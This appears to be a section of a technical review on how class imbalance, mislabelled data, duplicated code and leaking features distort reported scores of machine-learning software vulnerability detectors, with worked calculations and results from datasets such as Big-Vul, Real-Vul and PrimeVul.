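When positives are rare, mislabelling a small share of the negatives can make a large share of the positive labels wrong. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 functions are vulnerable and all 3,000 are labelled correctly, but 2% of the 97,000 safe functions are labelled "vulnerable". That adds 1,940 wrong labels, so 39% of the 4,940 positive labels are wrong. With 50,000 functions in each class, the same error rate makes only 2% of the positive labels wrong.

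| Truly vulnerable | Wrong positive labels | All positive labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 51,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 1,800 | 11,800 | 15% |
| 3,000 (3%) | 1,940 | 4,940 | 39% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 1,980 | 2,980 | 66% |
| 200 (0.2%) | 1,996 | 2,196 | 91% |

Balancing a dataset after labelling doesn't undo this, because resampling keeps the existing labels. In the 3% case, oversampling repeats each of the 4,940 positives about 19 times to match the 95,060 negatives. The 1,940 wrong labels among them become about 37,300, and the share of wrong labels in the whole training set rises from 2% to 20%. A network is also more likely to memorise a wrong label that appears 19 times in every pass through the data.

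Other remedies have the same weakness. Undersampling keeps all 1,940 examples wrongly labelled positive and discards negatives, most of which are labelled correctly, so 20% of the remaining labels are wrong. Giving the positive class a weight of 19 has the same effect as using 19 copies of each positive. SMOTE can spread the errors to new examples. If correctly and wrongly labelled positives were mixed at random, 63% of its synthetic examples would have at least one wrongly labelled parent.

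Focal loss increases the relative weight of mislabelled examples, because a good model assigns low probability to wrong labels. Suppose a model gives each of two non-vulnerable functions a 0.05 probability of being vulnerable, and one of them is mislabelled as vulnerable. The mislabelled function's ordinary loss is 58 times the other's, and its focal loss is about 21,000 times the other's.

When vulnerable functions are mislabeled as non-vulnerable, the trained model gives vulnerable functions lower scores. Rebalancing raises those scores, so it can recover some of the lost recall. However, oversampling repeats only the functions labeled vulnerable, so kinds of flaw that nobody reported become even rarer relative to the others.

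Cleaning should come before resampling, unless a method such as RobustTrainer handles both problems together. The order matters especially for confident learning, because oversampling puts copies of one function in several parts of the data, and the model may then have memorised the label it is being used to check.

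## Class ratio in the test set and the choice of metric

A detector's precision depends on how common vulnerable code is in the test set, so the same detector can reach 94% precision on one test set and 11% on another. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as long as the examples within each class are of the same kind. A reader can use these two rates to calculate precision at any other base rate. Precision on a realistic test set can be lower than the calculated value, because such a set usually adds new kinds of negatives as well as more of them.

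### Precision at another base rate

Let p be the share of functions that are vulnerable, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. A share pR of all functions is vulnerable and flagged, and a share (1 − p)F is sound but flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Ignoring p is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. The table shows its effect for a detector with R = 0.8 and F = 0.05.

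| Positives in the test set | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| One per 127 negatives | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 95.0% | 99.8% |

F1 falls with precision, although recall stays at 0.8 in every row. The MCC falls too. If q = pR + (1 − p)F is the share of functions that the detector flags, then

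MCC = (R − F) √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)).

Readers can convert a published precision P to a different class ratio without knowing F. A precision of P means P / (1 − P) true alarms for every false one, and this ratio is inversely proportional to the number of negatives per positive. For example, *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites a result for CodeJIT, a detector that judges commits. On roughly balanced data, CodeJIT found 80% of the commits that introduced a vulnerability, with a precision of 90%, or nine true alarms per false one. With 127 safe commits for each vulnerable one, this ratio would be 9/127, or 0.07, and the precision would be about 7%.

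If a paper prints the counts of true and false positives, a formula from Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, gives the same result:

adjusted precision = aTP / (aTP + bFP),

where a is the new share of positives divided by the share in the test set, and b is the same ratio for negatives.

### The better detector can change with the ratio

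A different base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A is the one above, and detector B finds fewer vulnerabilities but raises far fewer false alarms (R = 0.5, F = 0.005).

| Positives in the test set | F1 of A | F1 of B | MCC of A | MCC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 3% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| One per 127 negatives | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

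Researchers using a balanced test set would recommend A, but B would work better for a team searching a real code base. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that rankings by PR-AUC can reverse in the same way, with one classifier ahead when 10% of examples are positive and the other ahead at 0.1%. They warn that researchers could pick the ratio at which their own method wins.

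### Testing on whole code bases

Most vulnerability datasets take their negatives from the files or commits around a fix. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, built Real-Vul to test detectors on the rest of each project's code as well. (ReVeal, whose lead author is also named Chakraborty, is by a different team.) Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from the ten projects with the most of them in Big-Vul and are split by fix date, with the oldest 80% used for training. The negatives are all other functions in a full snapshot of each project. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, or about 823 negatives per positive.

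LineVul, trained on Big-Vul as in its original study, did far worse on this test set than on Big-Vul's own:

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Real-Vul | 1% | 90% | 2% |

The base rate explains only part of this drop. Big-Vul has about 16 negatives per positive, so a model with 96% precision there would have about 32% on Real-Vul with the same error rates. The rest of the drop comes from a much higher false-positive rate. LineVul's Big-Vul results imply a rate of about 0.2%, but on Real-Vul it flagged 114,629 negatives, or roughly 13%. Functions from the rest of a project evidently looked different from the negatives in LineVul's training data. Some of the flagged functions may also have vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, which is why the study calls the negatives "uncertain".

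The recall of 90% is probably too high. Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, and LineVul was trained on a random 80% of that dataset, so its training data probably included most of the vulnerable functions in the test set.

Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues then retrained the detectors on Real-Vul's older functions. Trained with the natural class ratio, LineVul reached 99% accuracy and an F1 of 0. Trained with equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, it reached 99% recall and 11% precision. When they added dead code, which doesn't affect what a program does, to the vulnerable training functions, precision rose to 37% and recall fell to 65%.

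A recall of 99% on later vulnerabilities is suspiciously high. The positives came from Big-Vul and the negatives from project snapshots, so the model might have told the classes apart by a difference in how they were extracted. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.51 for this model, which cannot be right if it describes the same predictions, because a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of about 1% must have an AUROC of at least 0.98.

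### Testing on every commit

Earlier studies of models that classify commits used only commits that introduced a vulnerability, as positives, and commits that fixed one, as negatives. Nguyen and colleagues added the remaining C and C++ changes from the histories of FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, for a total of 1,081,882 commits. They trained eight models on older commits and tested them on newer ones, leaving out CodeJIT for Linux because it needed too much computing time.

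| | Introducing and fixing commits only | All commits |
|---|---|---|
| Linux: positives in the test set | 35% | 0.6% |
| Linux: average PR-AUC | 0.805 | 0.016 |
| Linux: average AUROC | 0.853 | 0.641 |
| FFmpeg: positives in the test set | 35% | 2.5% |
| FFmpeg: average PR-AUC | 0.833 | 0.091 |
| FFmpeg: average AUROC | 0.884 | 0.738 |

The shares of positives in this table follow from the study's commit counts, which give 170 safe commits per vulnerable one in the Linux test set. The paper's text gives this ratio as 127 in one place and 217 in another. At 170, the detector in the first example would have a precision of 9% instead of 11%.

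The 98% drop in PR-AUC on Linux overstates how much worse the models became, because random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.35 on the first test set and 0.006 on the second. AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio, so its fall from 0.853 to 0.641 is better evidence that the models ranked commits less well.

One likely reason is that all the negatives in the narrower test were fixes. Several of the models use 14 measurements, one of which records whether a commit fixes a defect, so a model could score well on that test by recognising fixes. Recognising fixes is little help in classifying a million ordinary changes.

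The ranking of the models also changed. On Linux, JITFine, a detector built on CodeBERT, had a higher PR-AUC than a plain logistic regression on the narrow test (0.885 versus 0.788) but a lower one on all commits (0.005 versus 0.023). JITFine's result on all commits was no better than chance.

The usual remedies for imbalance helped little. Undersampling raised the average PR-AUC on Linux from 0.016 to 0.062, mainly because it helped JITFine and another neural model that had learned nothing from the full training data. Logistic regression stayed at 0.023. On FFmpeg, oversampling lowered the average from 0.092 to 0.084, SMOTE hardly changed it, and focal loss reduced the F1 of both models tested with it to 0.

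### Easy and hard negatives

Two test sets with the same class ratio can give very different scores. *The impact of hard and easy negative training data on vulnerability prediction* (Al Debeyan, Madeyski and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of negative for Java methods. Hard negatives are the repaired versions of vulnerable methods, which often differ from them by a line or two. Easy negatives are random methods from the latest version of a project, many of them trivial. The table shows the results of a random forest trained and tested on each mixture.

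| Negatives per vulnerable method | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hard | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 1 hard, 1 easy | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 hard, 5 easy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 5 easy | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Leaving out one hard negative per positive raised the MCC from 0.66 to 0.80. A study that draws its negatives only from random code will therefore report better detection than one that includes the repairs. The choice of negatives also changed which of 16 classifier types an automatic search selected as best: an SVM for hard negatives alone, nearest neighbours for the two mixtures and a random forest for easy negatives alone.

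Detectors trained on one kind of negative did badly on the other. LineVul had an F1 of 0.92 on its original data, where nearly all negatives are easy. When Al Debeyan and colleagues trained it on easy negatives and tested it on hard ones, the F1 was 0.68 and the MCC only 0.22. Flagging every method in that test set would have given an F1 of about 0.67. LineVul had an F1 of 0.01 when it was trained on hard negatives and tested on easy ones.

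In tests on entire projects, results improved as the researchers added easy negatives to the training data, up to about 15 per vulnerable method. Also including the repaired versions of the vulnerable methods helped LineVul but not the models based on code measurements.

### What each metric hides

| Metric | What it can hide when positives are rare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model finds almost nothing | VulBERTa on Big-Vul: accuracy 94.4%, F1 0.2% |
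| F1 | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms | 0.47 for A at 3% positives and for B at one per 127 negatives |
| MCC | Its own dependence on the class ratio | 0.76 or 0.29 for the same detector |
| AUROC | Too many false alarms at every useful threshold | TLEL on Linux: AUROC 0.787, PR-AUC 0.027 |
| PR-AUC | Whether a low score comes from a weak model or from rare positives | 0.03 is chance level at 3% positives but five times chance at 0.6% |

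*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) reports the result for VulBERTa, a pretrained code model, which it tests alongside three other detectors. TLEL, one of the models in the commit study, combines many decision trees.

Accuracy is the least informative of the five metrics when positives are rare, but it is still common. Brabec and Machlica cite a review of 517 papers on imbalanced classification, 201 of which used accuracy. They also found papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the majority class.

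Researchers disagree more about the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 1. In network security, where false alarms are a serious problem, Brabec and Machlica consider only rates up to 0.0001 useful, so 99.99% of that range is irrelevant to them. They suggest calculating the area over the useful range only.

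PR-AUC gives more weight to low false-positive rates than ROC-AUC does, so many researchers prefer it for rare classes. If one model's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the two metrics agree on which model is better. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that if the curves cross, the metrics may disagree, and PR-AUC then favours the model that does better at low false-positive rates. It also warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise for small samples with few positives.

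*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common view that PR-AUC is generally better for rare classes. It shows that PR-AUC can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. In a test set that mixes software projects, PR-AUC would favour improvements on the projects with the largest share of known vulnerabilities. Neither PR-AUC nor ROC-AUC measures performance at a specific threshold that a team could use, so recall at a stated low false-positive rate is more informative for choosing a detector.

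### Capping the false-positive rate

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* introduced the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S). The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most a fixed share of sound functions (0.5% in the paper), then reports the share of vulnerable functions it misses. On Big-Vul, CodeBERT had 95.6% accuracy and an F1 of 63%, but its VD-S was 82%, so it found fewer than one in five vulnerable functions at that limit.

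The score doesn't change with the class ratio, because it uses only the error rates within each class. The cap on the false-positive rate still has to suit the code base. In Real-Vul, Chromium has about 150,000 functions without a known vulnerability, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean 750 false alarms. For at least half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate must be no higher than Rp / (1 − p), where R is recall and p is the share of functions that are vulnerable. If one function in 500 is vulnerable and recall is 50%, the limit is about 0.1%.

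A VD-S from a small test set is unreliable. With 1,000 negatives, a 0.5% cap on the false positive rate allows five false alarms, so a few unusual functions can determine where the threshold falls.

### Pairing a function with its repaired version

A detector may flag a function because it handles memory or network input, without detecting the flaw in it. Paired tests check for this by giving the detector the vulnerable function and its repaired version separately. PrimeVul includes 5,480 such pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. Each pair has one of four outcomes, shown here with CodeBERT's results on pairs from Big-Vul.

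| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | not flagged | 22.6% |
| Both vulnerable | flagged | flagged | 48.3% |
| Both benign | not flagged | not flagged | 27.8% |
| Reversed | not flagged | flagged | 1.2% |

Tossing a coin for each function would give 25% in every row, so CodeBERT's share of correct pairs is below chance. But when it labelled the two versions differently, it was right about 95% of the time, so it distinguished some pairs correctly. Papers should report all four outcomes, because the share of correct pairs alone would make CodeBERT look no better than guessing.

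Lu and Lagaisse combined paired tests with a more realistic class ratio in VentiVul. It covers 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onwards, with 263 function pairs and all the other functions in the affected files. About 2% of its 13,326 functions are vulnerable. LineVul, trained on Devign, found every vulnerable function but had a precision of 2% and got none of the pairs right, because it flagged nearly every function as vulnerable.

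The best of the detectors trained in the study got 5.3% of the pairs right. The best of four open-weight language models, Mistral-Small-24B with a few examples in the prompt, got 5.75%. All four were released before May 2025 and had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

Testing a detector on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code measures a narrower skill than searching a code base requires. Al Debeyan and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on repaired versions is useful once a developer suspects a method and wants to know whether it contains the necessary check. Such a detector may still raise far too many alarms on ordinary code. Paired tests also depend on correct labels. If a pair comes from a caller that the fix merely updated, neither version contains the flaw, so there is no vulnerable version to identify.

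### When a balanced test set is useful

Balanced test sets take little work to build, and they estimate recall with a small margin of error because they contain many positives. Suppose a team can label or run 1,000 functions, and the detector's true rates are R = 0.8 and F = 0.05. The margins below are for 95% confidence.

| Test set | Positives | Negatives | Margin for recall | Margin for the false-positive rate |
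|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% positives | 30 | 970 | ±14 points | ±1.4 points |
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | ±3.5 points | ±1.9 points |

The balanced set is much better for comparing how many vulnerabilities two detectors find, but worse for estimating precision in real use, which depends heavily on F when positives are rare. The margin of 1.9 points for F alone means that precision at a 3% base rate could be from 26% to 44%. For detector B, with F = 0.005, 500 negatives would produce two or three false alarms on average, too few to estimate F.

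Brabec and Machlica advised in 2018 that a test set should match the real class distribution as closely as possible. Two years later, in the paper with Komárek, they argued that matching the ratio is unnecessary and can do harm, because a team may have to discard some of its few positives to reach a very low share, which makes the estimate of recall worse. Brabec and colleagues recommend collecting enough examples of both classes to measure R and F precisely, then calculating precision for each base rate of interest. They prove that the resulting uncertainty in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in R and F (the margin of error divided by the estimated rate).

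The best test set usually contains every available positive and as many negatives as is practical. The negatives should be a random sample of the code that the detector will search, because no formula can correct for a missing kind of negative.

A team can also report results at both the original class ratio and a balanced one, as *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) does for network attack detection. It kept all 163,513 harmless records and reduced the attacks to the same number, without changing the models or thresholds. The false-positive rate stayed the same, so any difference in precision or F1 came from the mix of test examples.

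### Figures that make a score convertible

The four cells of the confusion matrix are enough to calculate R, F and the test set's class ratio, and from these every single-threshold metric at any base rate. If a paper prints only precision, recall and the share of positives p, a reader can still recover the false-positive rate:

F = R × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p).

An F1 or PR-AUC value alone cannot be converted to a different class ratio, even when the original ratio is known, because different combinations of errors can give the same value. Papers that report PR-AUC should therefore also publish the share of positives and the ROC curve, or at least the recall at several low false-positive rates. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic axis, so that readers can find the precision for their own code.

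Researchers also need to state how they chose the threshold, where the negatives came from, and whether they include repaired versions. The exact formula for each metric can matter too. Nguyen and colleagues print a formula for the MCC that gives values from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no association. But their results fit the ordinary version, since models that ranked commits no better than chance have an MCC of 0.

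## How wrong test labels change a reported score

Wrong labels in a test set can make a model look worse or better than it is. The score falls if the label errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, because the model loses credit for correct answers. It rises if the model has learned to reproduce the label errors. Inflated scores are more likely with mined data, because the same rule usually labels both the training set and the test set.

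### Errors that a model shares with the labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions labelled vulnerable and 43% of these labels are wrong, about the share that Zhang and Chen corrected in Big-Vul. The set then has 570 vulnerable functions and 430 mislabelled ones, such as callers that a developer edited during a repair. Assume for now that all the non-vulnerable labels are correct.

One model has learned to recognise code that security fixes tend to change. It flags a random 800 of the 1,000 functions labelled vulnerable, plus 80 functions labelled non-vulnerable, so its measured precision is 800/880, or 0.91. Only 57% of the 800 functions (456) are actually vulnerable, so its true precision is 456/880, or 0.52.

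A second model has learned to recognise vulnerable code. It flags the same 456 vulnerable functions and the same 80 others, but none of the 430 mislabelled ones.

| | First model, measured | First model, true | Second model, measured | Second model, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The worse model scores higher on these test labels. Even a perfect detector, which flags exactly the 570 vulnerable functions, would have a measured recall of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73, below the first model's F1 of 0.85.

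The direction of the error depends on how often a model flags the mislabelled functions. If w is the share of wrong positive labels, R the true recall and M the share of mislabelled functions that the model flags, then

measured recall = (1 − w)R + wM.

The first model has M = R, so its measured recall is right but its measured precision is far too high. The second has M = 0, so its measured recall is too low.

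Missed positive labels in the test set lower the measured precision, because correct flags count as false alarms. If 40 of the 80 other functions contained unreported vulnerabilities, the second model's true precision would be 496/536, or 0.93, instead of 0.85.

Using the same labelling rule for training and test data can also hide the benefit of cleaning the training labels. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) removed suspicious labels from the training data of a model that predicts which apps will disappear from the store. None of the removal settings raised the AUROC above the original 0.79. The paper points out that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so a better model would still lose points for correct answers. However, the three noise detectors agreed on less than 1% of the apps, and cleaning so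 few labels could hardly have changed the score anyway.

### Scoring the same model on corrected labels

Researchers can measure the effect of test labels alone by correcting them and scoring the same model again. Croft and colleagues did this for LineVul, using the 70 functions from each dataset that they had checked by hand and kept out of the model's training data. Precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A, while recall did not change significantly.

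All of these functions originally had the label "vulnerable", so every flag counted as correct and precision started at 100%. If LineVul had flagged mislabelled functions at the same rate as vulnerable ones, precision would have fallen by 20, 46 and 71 percentage points, matching the shares of wrong labels. The actual drops were slightly larger, so LineVul seems to have flagged mislabelled functions at a rate at least as high, although samples of 70 are too small to show that the rate was higher.

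Zhang and Chen re-scored five detectors on much larger test sets, using the labels from their automated attacks. CodeT5 and LineVul process code as text, while DeepDFA, Devign (a detector that shares its name with the dataset) and ReVeal process it as a graph. The table shows the F1 scores of models trained on the original labels.

| Detector | Big-Vul, original test labels | Big-Vul, corrected | DiverseVul, original test labels | DiverseVul, corrected |
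|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

F1 fell for all five detectors on both datasets. On Big-Vul, LineVul's precision fell from 0.907 to 0.467, but its recall stayed at about 0.81. The precision figures imply that about 72% of its false alarms under the corrected labels were functions that the audit had relabelled as non-vulnerable. We would expect this from a model that has partly learned the labelling rule.

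Zhang and Chen also removed undecided cases and duplicates from the test set, so the corrected set has fewer vulnerable functions but a similar number of ordinary false alarms. Without the relabelled functions, LineVul's precision was still only 0.757. Wrong labels therefore explain much of its drop in precision, but probably not all of it.

Relabelling barely changed LineVul's AUROC, which fell from 0.965 to 0.960. AUROC compares vulnerable functions with all the negatives, and the relabelled functions are only a few percent of those negatives. Precision is affected more because it is calculated only from the flagged functions, where relabelled ones are common. A high AUROC on a mined dataset is therefore weak evidence that the positive labels are correct.

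### Scoring a retrained model

Zhang and Chen then retrained the detectors on corrected labels. Four of the five improved on each dataset when scored on the corrected test set. But this test set contains the relabelled functions as negatives, and the new training data contains many similar functions that were also relabelled as negatives. Zhang and Chen therefore also scored both versions of each detector on a common test set without the relabelled functions. The table shows F1 before and after retraining.

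| Detector | Big-Vul, corrected test set | Big-Vul, common test set | DiverseVul, corrected test set | DiverseVul, common test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| LineVul | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| DeepDFA | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.22 |
| Devign | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
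| ReVeal | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.20 |

On Big-Vul, the gains of CodeT5, LineVul and Devign became losses on the common test set. Retraining made CodeT5 less likely to flag a function as vulnerable, so it found 70% of the vulnerable functions instead of 83%. It still scored higher on the full corrected set because it also stopped flagging many of the relabelled functions.

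That is a real improvement if the corrections are right, since a useful detector should ignore functions that a developer merely adjusted during a repair. But the retrained model may have learned which functions this audit tends to reject. Results on the two test sets can't show which explanation is correct, because the same audit labelled the training data.

Relabelling barely changed the gains of four detectors on DiverseVul. The audit relabelled only 11% of that dataset's positives, compared with 43% in Big-Vul, so the relabelled functions had little influence on the score. Zhang and Chen trained each version only once, so the smaller differences in both tables may be due to chance.

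A test set labelled by a separate process is a better check. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called BenchVul, which has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of 25 dangerous types of flaw. Seven researchers reviewed the examples and judged 92% of them correct. The table compares UniXcoder's scores on held-out data from its training dataset and on BenchVul.

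| Training data | Same dataset | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

TitanVul is the team's own training set, filtered by language models. When each model was tested on held-out data from its own dataset, the one trained on TitanVul scored lowest, but it scored highest on BenchVul. A score on held-out data from the same source is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the training data. The comparison somewhat favours TitanVul because language models also filtered the candidates for BenchVul, so both sets may contain the kind of example that these filters tend to keep.

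### Copies in the training and test data

Even when every label is correct, a score can be too high if the same function is in both the training set and the test set, because the model may have memorized its label. If the test set contains copies of a function with different labels, they lower the score, because the model gives identical code the same answer each time and so can't match every label.

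Croft and colleagues measured both effects with LineVul. In their count, near-copies have the same label and may differ in a few statements, while conflicting copies are identical except for layout and comments. The last four columns show the MCC.

| Dataset | Near-copies | Conflicting copies | Shared near-copies kept → removed | All conflicts kept | Conflicts removed from test set | Conflicts removed from both sets |
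|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.1% | 0.830 → 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.9% | 0.284 → 0.244 | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| D2A | 98% | 47% | 0.774 → 0.141 | 0 | 0 | 0.748 |
| Juliet | 84% | 25% | 0.909 → 0.814 | 0.910 | 0.987 | 0.999 |

Removing near-copies shared by the training and test sets lowered the score on three datasets and made no difference on Big-Vul. On D2A, recall fell from 63% to 5%. Each distinct function in D2A has 57 near-copies on average, partly because the dataset repeats a function for every flagged line and partly because two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, began as the same program.

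Copies of the same code have conflicting labels for different reasons in each dataset. In Big-Vul, a function may be labelled non-vulnerable in one commit and vulnerable in a later one, after someone discovered its flaw. In Devign, developers may merge a fix into another branch without describing it as a fix. D2A can contain the same warning from several commits, only one of which made the warning disappear. Juliet uses the same unsafe helper function in both flawed and sound programs.

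Merging datasets adds more copies. Li, Bui and colleagues found that 54% of the pairs in CVEfixes repeated another pair, and that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul. They also found that the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions are identical in 94% of Big-Vul's entries, but most of these entries must be the dataset's ordinary negatives, which no fix changed.

Merging datasets can inflate a reported score, as it did for VulRepair, a model based on CodeT5 that writes repairs for vulnerable functions. Its builders merged Big-Vul and CVEfixes, split the combined data at random, and reported that 44% of the model's repairs exactly matched the developer's. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test examples were also in the training set. They then retrained the model six times on each version of the data.

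| Data | Average share of exact repairs |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.42% |
| Shared copies removed from the test set | 13.17% |
| Shared copies removed from the training set | 8.91% |

The second kind of cleaning left 4,387 training examples instead of 5,183, which may explain the lower score. When Yadav and Wilson also removed code that appeared under different flaw types, the scores fell further, to 10.27% and 7.14%. Copying therefore explains most of the original result, and inconsistent labels contributed little to it.

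*Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024) had already traced the problem to the random split. Its researchers came within 0.2% of the published score on the original data, so faulty replication probably doesn't explain the drop. The VulRepair dataset had received a badge for independently evaluated research materials, but the evaluation evidently didn't require a check for duplicates.

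### Labels that leak into the inputs

A model can also receive the label through its input features. Researchers selected 23 "golden features" to predict whether developers would act on a warning from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. Models using these features reached up to 98% precision and 96% recall. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) replicated the results in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* and found two errors in the experiment.

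The first was in five features that describe related warnings, for example the share of warnings in the same file that developers acted on. The program calculated these features from the warnings' final labels, including the label it was supposed to predict. These labels depend on whether a warning was still present two years later, which nobody could know when using the tool.

The second error was duplication. The training data came from one version of each project and the test data from a version up to six months later, so most warnings were in both. Only 2,615 of the 15,695 test warnings were new.

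| Model or rule | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All golden features, original data | 0.88 |
| Only the five leaking features, original data | 0.83 |
| Label copied from a training warning of the same type in the same class, original data | 0.75 |
| Leaking features removed | 0.38 |
| Leaking features and duplicates removed | 0.31 |

After both corrections, predicting that developers would act on every warning gave a higher average F1 (0.37) than the model did. Kang and colleagues also rebuilt the leaking features from information available at the time. The model's F1 rose to 0.38, but predicting action on every warning reached 0.43 on the same data.

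The labels were also unreliable. Kang and colleagues read 1,357 warnings that the rule had labelled as worth acting on because they had disappeared. They agreed with the label for 49%, judged 13% to be false alarms and could not decide about the rest, often because developers had rewritten the surrounding code for another reason.

Changing the waiting period from two years to four raised the average share of positive labels from 40% to 54% and the model's F1 from 0.39 to 0.57. AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the higher F1 came from the larger share of positives rather than from the model getting better at distinguishing the warnings.

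### Scores from word counts alone

A simple baseline that scores well can show that a dataset is easier than the task it represents. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging everything |
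|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the share of positives that Risse and colleagues give for each dataset. The Devign result is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every function would give a slightly higher F1 than the word counts. Accuracy is better evidence here. Word counts gave 63%, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common label and 68% for the best published model.

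The word-count model came close to the best detector on Big-Vul but was almost useless on DiverseVul. The Big-Vul labels must be related to vocabulary, perhaps because some projects or types of function appear mostly in one class. A high score on Big-Vul is therefore not evidence that a model analyzes how a program works. The result doesn't prove that other detectors use the same shortcut, and some words, such as the name of an unsafe library function, are legitimate clues.

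### Why F1 fell from 68% to 3%

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, the 2024 PrimeVul paper, reports the best-known drop in a vulnerability detection score. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on Big-Vul and had an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. When trained on PrimeVul, it reached 18.05% on PrimeVul. The last column shows the share of vulnerable functions the model found when it could flag at most 0.5% of non-vulnerable functions.

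| Training data | Test data | F1 | Found at the 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% | 30.9% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 3.2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10.4% |

The two test sets differ in at least four ways:

- **Labels.** Audits found between 25% and 54% of Big-Vul's positive labels correct, compared with 86 to 92% under PrimeVul's rules. A model trained on Big-Vul gets credit there for learning a faulty rule, but not on PrimeVul.
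- **Copies.** In Big-Vul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also appear in the training data. PrimeVul's builders removed all such copies.
- **Time order.** Big-Vul's split is random, so a model can train on later code than it is tested on, and functions from one commit can end up in both sets. PrimeVul uses the oldest 80% of commits for training and the newest 10% for testing.
- **Class ratio.** Big-Vul has about 16 negatives per positive, and PrimeVul's test set has 36.

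The class ratio explains only a small part of the drop. The published accuracy and F1 imply that StarCoder2 found about 71% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions and flagged about 2% of the others. With the same error rates and PrimeVul's class ratio, its F1 would have been about 56%, but it found only about 12 of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable test functions.

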